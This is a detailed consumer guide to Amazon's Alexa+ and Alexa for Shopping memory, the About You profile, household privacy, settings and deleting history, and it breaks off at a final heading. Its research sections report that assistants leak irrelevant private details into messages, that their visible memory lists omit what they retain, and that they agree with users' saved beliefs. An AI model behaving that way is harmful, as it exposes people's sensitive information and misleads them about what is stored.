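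Amazon's defenders could add that the company drew conclusions from orders for years without showing them to anyone. If it now puts saved details on a page where customters can edit them, shoppers gain something, though how much depends on whether the page shows everything. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) checked whether five other assistants show users everything they remember: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They held conversations as invented people with 83 personal attributes, then compared each assistant's visible list of memories with what it could recall when asked about one attribute at a time.

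On average, the visible lists fell 21 percentage points short. The gap was zero for Claude and 35 points for Copilot, which showed no saved attributes in that test. Narrower questions also brought out a good deal that asking "what do you remember about me?" missed. Alexa wasn't in the audit, so its gap is unknown, but a short list on About You is weak evidence that Amazon has saved little.

### Do assistants keep details in their place?

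The case for joining the two kinds of data depends heavily on whether the software can tell which details belong in an answer. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of this ability. It used ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each, covering health, money, housing, relationships and other subjects. Each person had about 46 tasks that involved writing to someone, such as a landlord, bank or employer.

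For each task, another language model labeled which details the message needed and which would be inappropriate to include. It judged from the standpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy. The researchers counted only details that got the same label from all three, which left out borderline cases.

The models wrote each message five times. A private detail counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

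| Model | Private details leaked at least once | Needed details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of the information its messages needed. When told to be careful, GPT-5 leaked less but also included less of what was needed. Some of the leaks were bizarre. One message to a landlord about a lease included the suspension of the tenant's nursing license, and one to a loan officer included progress with weight loss.

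Leaks also built up with use. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the private details after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each. If a model has probability p of leaking a detail on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per request, that is 63% after 100 requests, which a busy household could make in a week or two.

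Mireshghallah and colleagues studied messages to outsiders, whereas a shopping assistant mostly answers the shopper, who already has the information. The models they tested are also old. But Alexa+ can draft and send emails from a linked account, and it uses the same memory as the store. On a shared speaker, anyone in the room can also hear the answer.

More recent work on messages to outsiders has had mixed results. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept leaks below 5% after 48 CIMemories tasks, against about 26% for the same small model without it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it leak more, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute unprompted in a visa application. In *BenchPreS*, the models that followed saved preferences most closely also applied them most often where they didn't belong. When Jarin and colleagues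 had Gemini send emails this summer, it revealed 71% of the fictional person's details to the recipient at least once.

*PersistBench* is closer to shopping because the assistant replies to the user. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models a short list of saved facts and a question about a different area of life. A model failed if at least one of three replies clearly used a saved fact that was irrelevant to the question. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 40%. Amazon has said that Rufus used a Claude Sonnet model, but not which version, and Amazon adds its own instructions and software.

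Those rates are far higher than a shopper should expect day to day, because the researchers searched for combinations of saved facts and questions that made models fail. When they shuffled the facts among the questions, failures dropped to between a half and a twelfth of that level. Many failures came from a broad theme connecting two unrelated subjects. A shopping equivalent might be a reply that mentions someone's treatment for anxiety when they ask for a calming bedside lamp.

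The researchers also tried sending the model only the saved facts that resembled the question. A strict filter cut leaks from 50% to zero, but the model then failed to use a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A second language model did better as a filter, cutting leaks to 31% while missed memories rose from 19% to 27%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) looks at grouping memories by subject instead of giving the model one list. Amazon hasn't published how it selects or groups saved details for an answer.

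*PersistBench* also found that when a saved fact recorded a user's belief, most models agreed with the belief even though the question called for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 98%, again on cases chosen to be difficult. This matters for anyone buying supplements or investments. A shopper who once told Alexa that magnetic bracelets help with arthritis has reason to be suspicious if the assistant later agrees.

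### Amazon's advice and what people say in passing

Some customers won't want Amazon to use certain information, such as sensitive personal data. Amazon's advice to them, on its help page for Alexa for Shopping, is "do not share it with Alexa".

Leaving out sensitive details is practical for someone typing, who can stop and delete a diagnosis, but much less practical for someone with wet hands who asks aloud for a reminder to take lithium at eight. That person can say "my tablet" instead, and the reminder will work just as well. But there is no discreet way to add a pregnancy test to a shopping list, and a question about a drug's side effects has to include the drug's name. Amazon's FAQ answer about buying through Alexa also covers orders from Amazon's own pharmacy.

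*What should AI forget?* (2026) found that participants were often unaware of what an assistant would remember, and sometimes revealed sensitive information because it was necessary for the task. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes and Claude stored 26, although the researchers never asked them to remember anything. When the researchers pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", the share Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. If Alexa behaves similarly, someone who forwards a school email beginning "please remember that Sam's allergy test is on Friday" could save more than they meant to.

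The advice also assumes that people can judge the consequences when they speak. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) objects to the whole practice of asking users for consent on the same grounds, because nobody can understand every relevant fact at the moment of agreeing. A remark that is harmless when made may become revealing after a later order. One person's discretion also doesn't stop a housemate from asking Alexa about that person's illness, or stop Amazon from inferring it from orders.

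A more workable rule is to share facts about things freely but be careful with facts about people. Telling Alexa the model of a dishwasher, the size of a printer cartridge or the width of an alcove saves a lot of trouble and would embarrass almost nobody. Shoe sizes and pet food are nearly as safe. Using a search engine on a personal phone for questions about health, faith, sex or debt keeps them out of Alexa's memory, though the search company may keep its own record. The answers will also be more general and won't take past orders into account.

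An allergy is harder to decide about. Telling the assistant makes sense for someone who buys a lot of food through it, as long as they still read the labels. For other details that are hard to decide about, it helps to imagine the Echo saying them aloud in front of visitors.

### Guests, partners and children

A guest may never have agreed to anything, and has to notice the Echo's light and know that it means the device is recording. The recording includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, and accidental activations can capture people who weren't speaking to Alexa. Recordings go into the history of the account the device belongs to, and Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* confirms that the customer can review them there. So whoever controls the account may be able to play back what a guest, a partner or a teenager asked.

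*Your Home Remembers* (2026), which describes an experimental voice assistant that helps households recall past conversations, sets a much higher standard. According to the paper, such a product would need consent from everyone it records, constant notice of recording, private modes, separate permissions for each person and checks on who is speaking, all before real use. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes giving each AI helper its own memory and having it ask before passing anything on. Something a teenager told an AI therapist would then reach the household manager only if the teenager agreed.

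Many assistants are designed for one user, and sharing them causes predictable problems. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved. It describes shared assistants that attached one person's history to another, and a voice assistant that could reveal one user's sensitive remark when a second user asked about it. Only 6 of the 118 risks it collects were set in households, so the evidence about homes is limited. *PiSAs* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with several users, does not break down who could see what when everyone shares one assistant, because by definition everyone can see everything.

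For couples, the most likely problem is a spoken alert. If the laptop in Amazon's price-alert example were a present, the Echo's announcement would spoil the surprise. An alert could also reveal something more serious, such as an interest in a book about leaving a violent partner. Laws on health data and other sensitive information may limit what a company does with that information, but they can't undo the disclosure once someone at home has heard an announcement.

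Children's questions may also affect a parent's shopping suggestions. If a seven-year-old spends a week asking Alexa about snakes, the parent might see suggestions for reptile lamps. Amazon doesn't explain whose interests it updates when it can't tell who spoke.

### Household profiles and voice ID

A household profile gives one person their own identity within a shared account or Alexa home. The shared memory belongs to the logged-in profile, which is easy to identify on a phone because each adult normally uses their own account. Nobody logs in to a kitchen speaker before asking it a question, so the speaker needs another way to tell people apart.

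Voice ID lets Alexa recognize who is speaking. Amazon builds a model of a person's voice, stores it in the cloud and keeps updating it. Alexa can then call the person by name and personalize its answers. Echo devices with cameras can also recognize faces, using a feature called visual ID, and may show a recognized person relevant reminders and news. Amazon deletes a voice or face model if the person hasn't been recognized for 18 months.

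Voice ID may give people in a household more privacy from each other by keeping one person's suggestions away from another, but it reduces their privacy from Amazon, which needs a model of each voice. If a customer chooses Amazon's strictest recording setting, which saves no voice recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on the account. Automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months can also stop voice ID from working if it removes the recordings Amazon used to create it.

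Amazon gives no error rate for voice ID in its FAQs, but it warns parents that Alexa may not always recognize a child. Chen and colleagues found research in which assistants mistook a nearby person, or someone with a similar voice, for the main user. That person could then change a request or access information meant for someone else. Sisters, or a father and his grown son, may sound alike, so they have more reason to worry about this than most couples.

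Notes saved with Remember This may be exposed even if Alexa recognizes every voice correctly. Amazon warns that they "may be accessible to anyone using your Alexa-enabled devices" and makes no exception for people with a voice ID. That makes them a poor place for a door code, a diagnosis or a list of gift ideas.

### Settings, defaults and what they cost

Voice purchasing is on by default, and Alexa doesn't ask for a code unless the customer sets one. Most homes can go through the settings below in order, but a family with small children may want to start at the bottom.

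| Choice | Default | What it costs or leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate profiles | Only people whom someone has added have one | Takes time to set up, and a shared Echo still has to work out who is speaking |
| Voice ID | Off until a person creates one | Amazon stores a model of the voice, and recognition can fail |
| Purchase code | Off, while voice purchasing is on | The buyer says the code aloud, so others can learn it |
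| Microphone off | On, waiting for the wake word | No voice requests until someone presses the button again |
| Follow Up Mode off | On after joining Alexa+ | People have to repeat the wake word for every request |
| Amazon Kids on a device | Off | Adults get the children's version on that device too |

The purchase settings are in the Alexa app, under More, Settings, Account Settings and then Voice Purchasing. A code will stop a visitor or a toddler, but probably not an older child who has overheard it. Turning voice purchasing off is safer, and is little inconvenience for anyone who usually orders on a phone. Neither setting necessarily covers purchases through a skill that has its own payment details. Amazon will refund a child's accidental digital purchase if the customer asks within seven days. Its ordinary return policy applies to physical goods from its store.

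The microphone button is the strongest of these controls because it disconnects power to the microphones. A red light comes on when they are off. On an Echo with a camera, the button can also cut power to the camera. Pressing it doesn't affect details already in the memory or what people type into the app. The speaker also still works, so muting the microphones doesn't prevent announcements.

Follow Up Mode is worth turning off in a room where people talk to each other, because Alexa can mistake the next remark for a request. On some Echo Show models, the mode also lets a person who is in view of the camera and facing the screen interrupt Alexa without the wake word. Anyone can turn it off by saying "Alexa, turn off Follow Up Mode", but a housemate can turn it back on just as easily.

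Parents can turn on Amazon Kids for a whole device or create a voice ID for the child. The first option gives everyone who uses the device the children's version, with voice purchasing from Amazon turned off. A voice ID is more convenient on a shared speaker, but the parental controls don't apply if Alexa fails to recognize the child. Even a recognized child may be able to join in with an adult's music or skills. Putting a cheap Echo in the child's room with Amazon Kids always on, and setting a purchase code on the one in the kitchen, is better than relying on voice recognition.

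Even with Amazon Kids, Amazon keeps children's recordings and transcripts so that parents can review them, and also uses them to train its models. Its handling of children's recordings led to a US legal case in 2023.

### A surprise present with an Echo Show in the kitchen

Dana wants to buy Lee a telescope. They live together and share an Echo Show, which Dana set up with the Amazon account on Dana's phone. On the train, Dana opens the Amazon Shopping app, asks Alexa for Shopping to compare beginner telescopes, and sets a price alert on one.

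Going by Amazon's description, the conversation is now available to Alexa on other devices under Dana's profile. The price alert is the biggest risk, because an Echo can announce it while Lee is making breakfast. Lee might also ask the Echo Show for weekend ideas and hear about stargazing, though this is a guess at how the system would behave. That outcome is more likely if Lee has no voice ID and Alexa treats everyone in the kitchen as Dana.

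Creating a voice ID for Lee should help with the weekend question, but the speaker will announce a price alert no matter who is in the room. Pressing the microphone button wouldn't stop it either. Do Not Disturb might, but Amazon says that setting blocks calls, messages and household announcements, and doesn't mention price alerts.

Dana could do the following:

1. Delete the price alert and check the price by hand. This may mean missing a short sale.
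2. Look through the notification settings in the Alexa app for anything that lets the Echo announce or display shopping updates, and turn it off until the birthday. Dana will then have to check the phone for deliveries.
3. Keep the telescope off any list that Lee can open, and don't ask Alexa to remember the plan.
4. While Lee is out, ask a friend to say to the Echo Show, "What have I been shopping for?" If the telescope comes up, Lee could get the same answer. If it doesn't, the secret is safer but not safe, since a differently worded question might still bring it out.

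If the kitchen Echo Show were on Lee's account and Dana shopped from a separate one, the telescope shouldn't come up on the device unless someone has added Dana's profile to it. Adding the profile would give Dana better answers at home, but it could also reveal Dana's shopping to Lee.

Dana's simplest option would be to research the telescope without signing in, or in another shop, and use the Amazon account only to place the order. Dana would lose the personal suggestions, but these would be of little use because they come from Dana's history and the telescope is for Lee. Amazon would still record the order, and eyepieces and star charts might appear among Dana's recommendations before the birthday.

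## Checking and correcting the About You profile

If Dana buys Lee's telescope, an entry about astronomy could also appear on About You, the account page that lists details Amazon uses to personalize shopping. Dana could remove the entry in a few clicks, but it would be harder to tell whether removing it had any effect.

Amazon introduced the page in May 2026 as a place where customers can add or update details and remove any they don't want used for personalization. An early version already existed in April. The screenshots of the free-text prompt that PPC Land reported on that month also show an "About you" section where shoppers could manage what Amazon had saved.

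### How to reach the page

Published directions differ. On 12 October, the radio host Kim Komando (2026) gave the following routes, one for computers and one for phones, in *Amazon keeps a secret list of guesses about you*.

On a computer:

1. Hover over "Hello" and your name at the top right, and click Account.
2. Under "Ordering and shopping preferences", click "Your Shopping preferences".
3. Scroll to the bottom of the page and click "Manage your information".

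In the Amazon Shopping app:

1. Tap the menu icon (three lines) in the bottom bar.
2. Tap Account, then "Shopping preferences", then "About you".

Pieter Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, gave the same directions for a computer in *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you* (Arntz, 2026), published four days earlier. The article's directions for the app start from a tab called You and add a step called Account Settings. Amazon's own directions from May are shorter. On a phone, customers open the Me tab, tap their name and then tap About You. On a computer, they hover over their name, click it (or click "Who's shopping? Select a profile") and then click About You.

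The New York Post repeated Amazon's directions on 7 October. The short route may still have worked then, or the newspaper may have copied it without trying it. Amazon may also give different customers different versions of the app. Anyone who can't find a tab with the right name can look for "Shopping preferences", which is in both October routes for the app.

The "Who's shopping?" link is a reminder to check which profile is active. People who share an account could otherwise edit a partner's details by mistake.

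### What the entries look like

Arntz found categories including "Home and Family", "Interests and Hobbies", "Brands" and "Product Preferences". Selecting a category opens a list of short statements, some based on stated data and others inferred.

An entry's wording doesn't always show whether Alexa guessed it or the customer stated it. "Probably owns a Shark robot vacuum", an entry Komando quotes, is obviously a guess. "Has a dog" could be a guess based on an order of dog food or something the customer once told Alexa.

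The Brands category may make this easier to check. In *"About You" section (beta) in your Amazon Buyer account*, a seller on the forum Sellers Ask Sellers described a list of brands that they supposedly "prefer" or "favor", with arrows leading to the orders behind each entry. Some of these preferences were based on a single purchase, perhaps of something on sale, even though the seller had consistently bought other brands for years. The seller had also noticed more products from recently bought brands while shopping, and thought these listed preferences were the reason.

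Such an arrow is worth following before removing an entry. If it leads to an order the shopper doesn't recognize, a housemate or a stranger might be using the account.

### Adding, editing and removing

To remove an entry, Arntz selected its category, then Remove, and then Remove again when Amazon asked for confirmation. Amazon also asks for a reason, but customers can leave that blank.

Komando describes a different method, in which the customer deselects the entry by clicking it and then clicks a yellow Save button. This also unsubscribes the customer from related emails. The two methods probably apply to different kinds of entry. The only item on Komando's list was about following the USC Trojans, a college sports team, and a website might offer that kind of interest as a button to switch on or off. A sentence such as "has flat buttocks" is more likely to have a Remove link.

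Adding a detail is simpler, because the prompt from April accepts any text. Komando recommends filling in real details such as shoe size, reasoning that better information leads to fewer strange guesses. This is plausible but unproven. According to PPC Land, Amazon hasn't published how it weighs details that shoppers declare against signals from their behavior, so someone who adds "I don't have a dog" may still see dog food because of last year's orders. A shoe size is worth adding anyway, since it's useful and reveals little.

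Amazon says customers can "provide feedback to update specific details", but the only steps its guide gives are to review and update the information. If there is no obvious way to edit an entry, removing it and adding a corrected version should have much the same effect.

Editing an entry is better than removing it when the entry is partly right. Suppose a grandmother buys diapers every month for the days her grandson spends with her, and finds an entry saying she has a baby at home. If she only removes it, Amazon still has the orders but no explanation for them. Replacing it with "I buy diapers for a grandson who lives elsewhere" explains the orders, but also tells Amazon about her grandson.

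Removal is better for any information the shopper doesn't want Amazon to use, even if it is true. It is also the right choice after a change such as the death of a dog, since few people would still want suggestions for the pet. Amazon mentions "life events" as a reason to update the page.

### Asking the assistant

Customers can also ask Alexa for Shopping, "What do you know about me?" Asking this and opening the About You page are useful for different things, although Amazon presents them as alternatives.

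| Task | Better route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing everything for the first time | The page, on a computer | A long list is easier to read there, and following an order is easier on a large screen |
| Removing an exact entry | The page | The shopper can see that the entry has gone |
| Fixing one detail while shopping | The assistant, by typing | It avoids the menus, but the shopper should check the page afterwards |
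| Finding details that the page may not show | The assistant, with narrow questions | It can also draw on orders and past conversations |
| Checking anything private | The page, or typing in the app | An Echo would read the answer aloud |

Narrow questions such as "What sizes do I wear?" or "Who do I buy presents for?" may reveal details that "What do you know about me?" misses, as narrow questions did in Jarin and colleagues' audit of other assistants.

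The assistant can also answer from records outside the About You profile. If it says that a shopper bought diapers in September, it may have looked up the order. In that case, nothing in the profile is wrong, and there may be nothing there to remove.

### What shoppers posted in October 2026

In early October, a shopper wrote on the social network Threads that her About You page included the statement "has flat buttocks". She suggested it might come from a pair of "butt scrunch leggings" she had bought. According to Komando, more than a million people saw the post in less than a day.

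Others then looked up their own entries, including the woman married to a man with thin legs, whom Loupia wrote about. *Has No Friends* (Landymore, 2026) took its headline from another of these entries. Bored Panda's *63 Hilarious Observations That Amazon Made About Shoppers Based On Their Purchases* collected dozens of screenshots, including one about a shopper's chest and weight. The woman who posted it called her other entries "pretty tame" and gave the example that she had a dog and a cat. Another shopper wrote "I am a 40 year old woman (with friends)", apparently in answer to a remark about having no friends.

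The posts are easy to verify because Bored Panda links to many of the originals, and it is unlikely that so many people faked their screenshots. Arntz also published screenshots of the categories and of an entry being removed, and Komando found an entry about the wrong college team. So the page clearly exists and includes personal guesses, some of them wrong.

The explanations are much less certain. Komando presents the leggings as the cause of the famous entry, while Arntz says only that the shopper thought they might be. Amazon also uses product reviews and conversations with the assistant, so some of the stranger remarks may come from things the customer stated and then forgot. A review complaining that trousers hung loose on "my husband's skinny legs" would explain that entry better than any order could. The chest measurement might come from a question about sizes.

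The posts also can't show how often Amazon is wrong, because people share funny or insulting entries rather than ordinary ones. Even some of the shared entries were right. One shopper felt "called out & seen at the same time" by an entry that Bored Panda describes as being about loving sports in romance novels without knowing much about real sports.

Press coverage added some confusion about dates. *Amazon has an ‘About You’ section that is creeping out customers* (Weiss, 2026), in the New York Post, reported that Amazon had "just dropped" the feature, which was by then five months old. The technology site Engadget followed with *How to find your Amazon 'About You' page* (Shanklin, 2026) on 12 October, and a Cincinnati television station published *What does Amazon think it knows about you?* (Nimmo, 2026) a day later.

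Amazon doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the posts. The explanations that Arntz and Weiss attribute to the company match its guide from May, so they can't be a response to anything that happened in October. Amazon may have given a statement to another outlet.

There is also no sign that Amazon changed the page because of the episode. When Komando described the page on 12 October, shoppers could still reach it on a computer by the same steps as on 8 October. Amazon could have changed how its systems write entries since then without announcing it, for example by blocking remarks about bodies. Shoppers would notice only that no new embarrassing entries appeared.

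### Why purchases mislead

An order shows that someone paid for a product, but not who will use it. Komando, who went to Arizona State, had a Trojans entry because of a lot of team merchandise bought for a son who had attended the University of Southern California.

Arntz adds that people also search on behalf of others or out of curiosity. Someone who searches for hearing aids might have trouble hearing, have a father who does, or have just read about what they cost. On a shared account, the profile can also describe one person based on another's orders. For example, it could attribute both partners' shoe sizes and hobbies to one person.

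A system could still make good guesses from patterns, since most people who regularly buy diapers have a baby. The following example uses invented numbers to show how quickly confidence in such a guess can grow, and how the guess can be wrong.

Suppose 8% of accounts have a baby at home. In a given month, 60% of those accounts buy diapers, and so do 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 accounts, 800 have a baby, and 480 of them buy diapers. Of the 9,200 without a baby, 276 buy them. That makes 756 buyers, of whom 480 have a baby:

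480 / (480 + 276) = 63%

A buyer who has made one purchase is more likely than not to have a baby, but a system that recorded "has a baby" for every such buyer would be wrong about more than a third of them.

Now suppose the same account buys diapers again the next month. If the two purchases are independent, meaning that buying in one month makes an account in either group no more or less likely to buy in the next, the probabilities multiply. Of the 800 accounts with a baby, 60% of 60% buy in both months, which is 288. Of the 9,200 others, 3% of 3% do, which is about 8:

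288 / (288 + 8) = 97%

The second purchase seems to settle the matter because the calculation treats the two purchases as independent. That assumption suits someone who occasionally needs a baby shower present and has a 3% chance of buying diapers each month. The grandmother buys them every month for the same reason, so her second order adds almost no new information about whether she has a baby at home.

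Suppose that 92 of the 276 buyers without a baby are grandparents like her, who buy every month. The other 184 are occasional buyers, and they are mostly different people each month. After two months, the buyers without a baby who bought both times are the 92 grandparents and about 4 occasional buyers. The probability of a baby is then 288 / (288 + 96), or 75%.

Parents also have shopping habits. Some buy diapers from Amazon every month, and others always buy them at a supermarket. If the same 480 parents buy every month, the figure after two months is 480 / (480 + 96), or 83%. The table also shows the figure after six months in a row.

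| Who buys regularly | One month | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every purchase is independent | 63% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| The 92 grandparents | 63% | 75% | 29% |
| The 92 grandparents and the 480 parents | 63% | 83% | 84% |

The surprising 29% follows from the assumptions. Each parent has only a 60% chance of buying in any month, so few parents will buy six times in a row, while every grandparent will. In the last row, which is closer to real life, the probability stops rising at about 84%, no matter how many more boxes the account orders. A system that wrongly treated the orders as independent would put the probability of a baby close to 100%, and would raise it further each time the grandmother did her usual shopping.

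Different kinds of evidence would help more than additional diaper orders. A crib order and a question about night feeds would suggest that the shopper is a parent, although a grandmother might produce both. A delivery address other than the shopper's own would suggest that she is buying for someone else's baby.

Rarer traits are also easier to get wrong. If only 1% of accounts had a baby, with the same 60% and 3% chances of buying, an account with one purchase would have only a 17% chance of having a baby. Many of the traits people would most dislike seeing on About You, such as an uncommon illness, are rare.

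Nobody outside Amazon knows whether its systems calculate probabilities like these before they write an entry. The word "probably" in the Shark vacuum entry suggests that they sometimes account for uncertainty, but they don't always seem to need much evidence, since they recorded the seller's one-off purchases as preferences.

Arntz points out that a useful recommendation is different from an accurate description of a person. The grandmother does want diapers, so suggesting them helps her even if Amazon has the wrong information about her household. The wrong information matters when Amazon uses it for something else, such as showing her breast pumps, or mentions it to her in an answer.

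### Is there a way to opt out of the guesses?

Arntz looked for a setting that would stop Amazon from making personal inferences and couldn't find one. Komando also concluded that "You can't stop the note-taking". In the United States, customers can remove entries one at a time after Amazon has made them.

There still seems to be no general US opt-out in December 2026, but the latest published check is Komando's from October, so it is worth checking the shopping preferences for a new switch. In Europe, Amazon's *2026 profiling report annex 1* describes a setting called "Recommendation Preferences" that lets customers opt out of all the inferences Amazon uses to personalize the store. Amazon's American guide also mentions "recommendation preferences" that customers could update before About You existed, but it doesn't state that these stop inferences, so they may not work the same way as the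 European setting.

Amazon argues that the page gives customers more control. Previously, they had to update recommendation preferences in one place and edit their browsing history in another. Now they have "a single place to view and edit their preferences", and they can read in plain words what used to affect them without their seeing it. By this argument, the October posts show the page working as intended, since the shopper with the leggings could read the remark and remove it.

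Arntz agrees that people should be able to see and remove the assumptions, but objects that they shouldn't have to correct a profile they never chose to fill out. A meaningful choice, Arntz argues, would let them decline personal inferences. AppleInsider's *Amazon's About You lets you help Amazon wreck your wallet even more* (2026) tells shoppers there is "nobody but yourself to blame" for giving Amazon the data.

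AppleInsider is right that Amazon got the information from its customers, but they provided orders and searches, and Amazon's software inferred any remark about someone's body. Blaming the shopper is also hard to justify for gifts and shared accounts, where the entry may describe someone who never gave Amazon any information.

Amazon has a strong argument for letting customers see its guesses about them. An opt-out that only hid the page would leave customers worse off, because Amazon could keep guessing without showing them the results. But letting customers see the guesses doesn't justify denying them a way to refuse them. Amazon already describes such a choice in Europe, so it is hard to argue that the store couldn't work with one.

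Customers can remove entries only if they know about the page, and many evidently learned of it from a joke five months after its launch. They also have to keep checking it, since each new order could lead to a new entry. Amazon doesn't say in its guide whether a similar purchase could restore an entry the customer has removed.

An opt-out would also have a drawback, because shoppers would lose good guesses along with bad ones, and those who never tell Amazon anything directly might get noticeably worse suggestions. Amazon could reduce this loss by asking customers to confirm a guess before using it, or by letting them switch off guesses about bodies, health and family while keeping those about products such as vacuum cleaners. Until Amazon offers such controls, Americans who object to being profiled can only keep removing entries or share less data with the company.

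### Testing whether a correction held

An entry that disappears from the page may still affect what the shopper sees. The grandmother could check this with a before-and-after test, which takes about half an hour spread over a week:

1. Take a screenshot of the entry about the baby, and note any orders it links to.
2. Start a new chat with Alexa for Shopping. Ask "What do you know about me?" and then "Who do I usually shop for?" Save both answers. Don't mention a baby, because that would put the subject into a new conversation that Amazon can also use.
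3. Search for something that a baby might affect, such as "laundry detergent", and note the first ten products that aren't sponsored. Do the same for "AAA batteries", which a baby shouldn't affect. Don't click on anything.
4. Remove the entry without adding a replacement yet. Close the page and open it again, preferably on another device.
5. Repeat the questions in a new chat and run both searches again.
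6. After a week, look at the page once more and repeat step 5. Avoid browsing or ordering baby products on the account during that week, and buy any diapers somewhere else.

The searches are the weakest part of the test. ZonGuru, a company that sells software to Amazon sellers, notes that Amazon has published nothing to show that it uses the About You profile in its ordinary keyword ranking. In ZonGuru's own example, a one-word search produced an answer from the assistant, with a personalized section that led with two products. If such an answer appears, its opening line and the products it names are better evidence than the list of results below. Ordinary results also change with prices and stock, so a change in the detergent results means little if the battery results changed just as much.

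| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The entry stays away and the assistant doesn't mention a baby | The correction has probably held | Check again after the next diaper order |
| The assistant mentions diaper orders but no baby | It is reading the order history | None, unless the orders themselves are a problem |
| The assistant still refers to a baby | Another entry or an old conversation includes it | Search the other categories, then delete the conversation, which involves a separate page |
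| The entry returns within a week | Amazon's system has probably drawn the same conclusion from the same orders | Remove it again and add the correct explanation |
| The detergent results don't change | The entry may never have affected them | Rely on the assistant's answers instead |

If the entry returns, the grandmother should save a second screenshot with the date. She could use it in a complaint to Amazon, and it would show that entries can return, which Amazon's guide does not make clear.

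If the entry passes the test, it has stayed off the page for a week and the assistant didn't bring it up when asked, but Amazon may still have the information. Amazon says removal is for details that customers don't want "used for personalization", which is a narrower promise than deleting them. PPC Land reports that Amazon hasn't published how long it keeps profile details.

The page may also be incomplete, like some of the visible lists in Jarin and colleagues' audit. If the assistant doesn't mention the baby, that is weak evidence too, since a question nobody tried might prompt it to.

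Some of Amazon's personalization doesn't need a written statement about the customer. According to PPC Land, Amazon has used language models since September 2024 to move details such as "gluten-free" to the top of a product description for people who often search for them. A statistical model could also keep suggesting baby products to the grandmother because of her past diaper orders, without producing a statement that About You could show. Those suggestions could continue for as long as the model uses those orders, even if no system at Amazon still has a record that she has a baby.

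## Deleting conversations and voice recordings

If the assistant still mentions a baby after the grandmother has removed the entry from About You, it may be using an old conversation. She can delete conversations on the Review Alexa History page, which lists her shopping chats and anything else she has said or typed to Alexa. The page shows the text of each request and Alexa's reply, and she can play the audio if Amazon still has it.

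Amazon groups requests that seem related, such as several questions about Paris in quick succession, into a single "chat". This affects deletion because Amazon counts its retention periods from the last request in a chat.

### Deleting one chat, a period or everything

These steps combine Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History* with Amazon's *Delete Voice and Text Chat History in the Alexa App*:

1. Open the Alexa app, tap More and then Alexa Privacy.
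2. Select Review Alexa History. Some of Amazon's help pages call it Review Voice History, and some versions of the app may too.
3. To delete one chat, select it. To delete a period, choose a date range and then the chats in it. To delete everything, select "Delete all History".
4. Look at the page again a day or two later. Recordings stay visible until Amazon has finished processing the request.

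Many people who use Alexa for Shopping have never installed the Alexa app. They can open the Alexa Privacy Settings page in a web browser instead, and an Echo Show has the same menu.

Users can also filter the history on this page by device or profile. Filtering before deleting is useful on a shared account, because "Delete all History" probably clears other people's chats too. Anyone who has moved their account from one country's Amazon store to another has to delete the history separately for each store. Messages sent to other people through Alexa aren't part of this history, so deleting it doesn't remove them.

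Most people can no longer delete their voice recordings by asking Alexa out loud. With the original Alexa, customers can turn on deletion by voice and then say "Delete what I just said" or "Delete my entire voice history". But Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* notes that spoken requests can't delete voice history with Alexa+. An Amazon article about customer trust tells readers they can "simply ask", which is true only of the original Alexa. Anyone who has relied on a spoken request should check the history page.

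### Choosing how long Amazon keeps chats

The retention setting is in the same part of the Alexa app, under More > Alexa Privacy > Manage Your Alexa Data > Voice and Typed Requests. TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them* lists four choices.

| Setting | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Stay until the customer deletes them | Stay until the customer deletes them | Nothing |
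| Delete after 18 months | Go 18 months after the last request in the chat | Go at the same time | Voice ID may fail if it relied on a deleted recording; older chats are no longer there to consult |
| Delete after 3 months | Go 3 months after the last request in the chat | Go at the same time | The same, but sooner |
| Don't save recordings | Go once Amazon has processed the request; all existing recordings go too | Go 30 days after the last request in the chat | Voice ID and playback of past requests |

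Amazon warns that any deletion may make Alexa less personal and less accurate. An older British help page, Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings Automatically*, adds that "Don't save" may not take effect for up to 36 hours.

The name of the last setting is misleading. Amazon still keeps the text for 30 days, though the name might suggest that it keeps nothing. The setting also deletes typed requests sooner than the other three do, though people who only type might think it doesn't affect them. It is the best choice for someone who doesn't use voice ID and rarely looks up old chats.

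Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* gives only one reason for the 30 days, which is to help customers review their conversations. Amazon's privacy FAQ adds a second, which is to improve Alexa and Amazon's other services.

Amazon probably still has all the recordings and transcripts of customers who have never opened this setting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Alexa saved them indefinitely by default, even if nobody had used the account for years. Amazon doesn't name a default in its current FAQs, but it describes automatic deletion as optional, so the default probably hasn't changed.

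### A chat last used on 10 June

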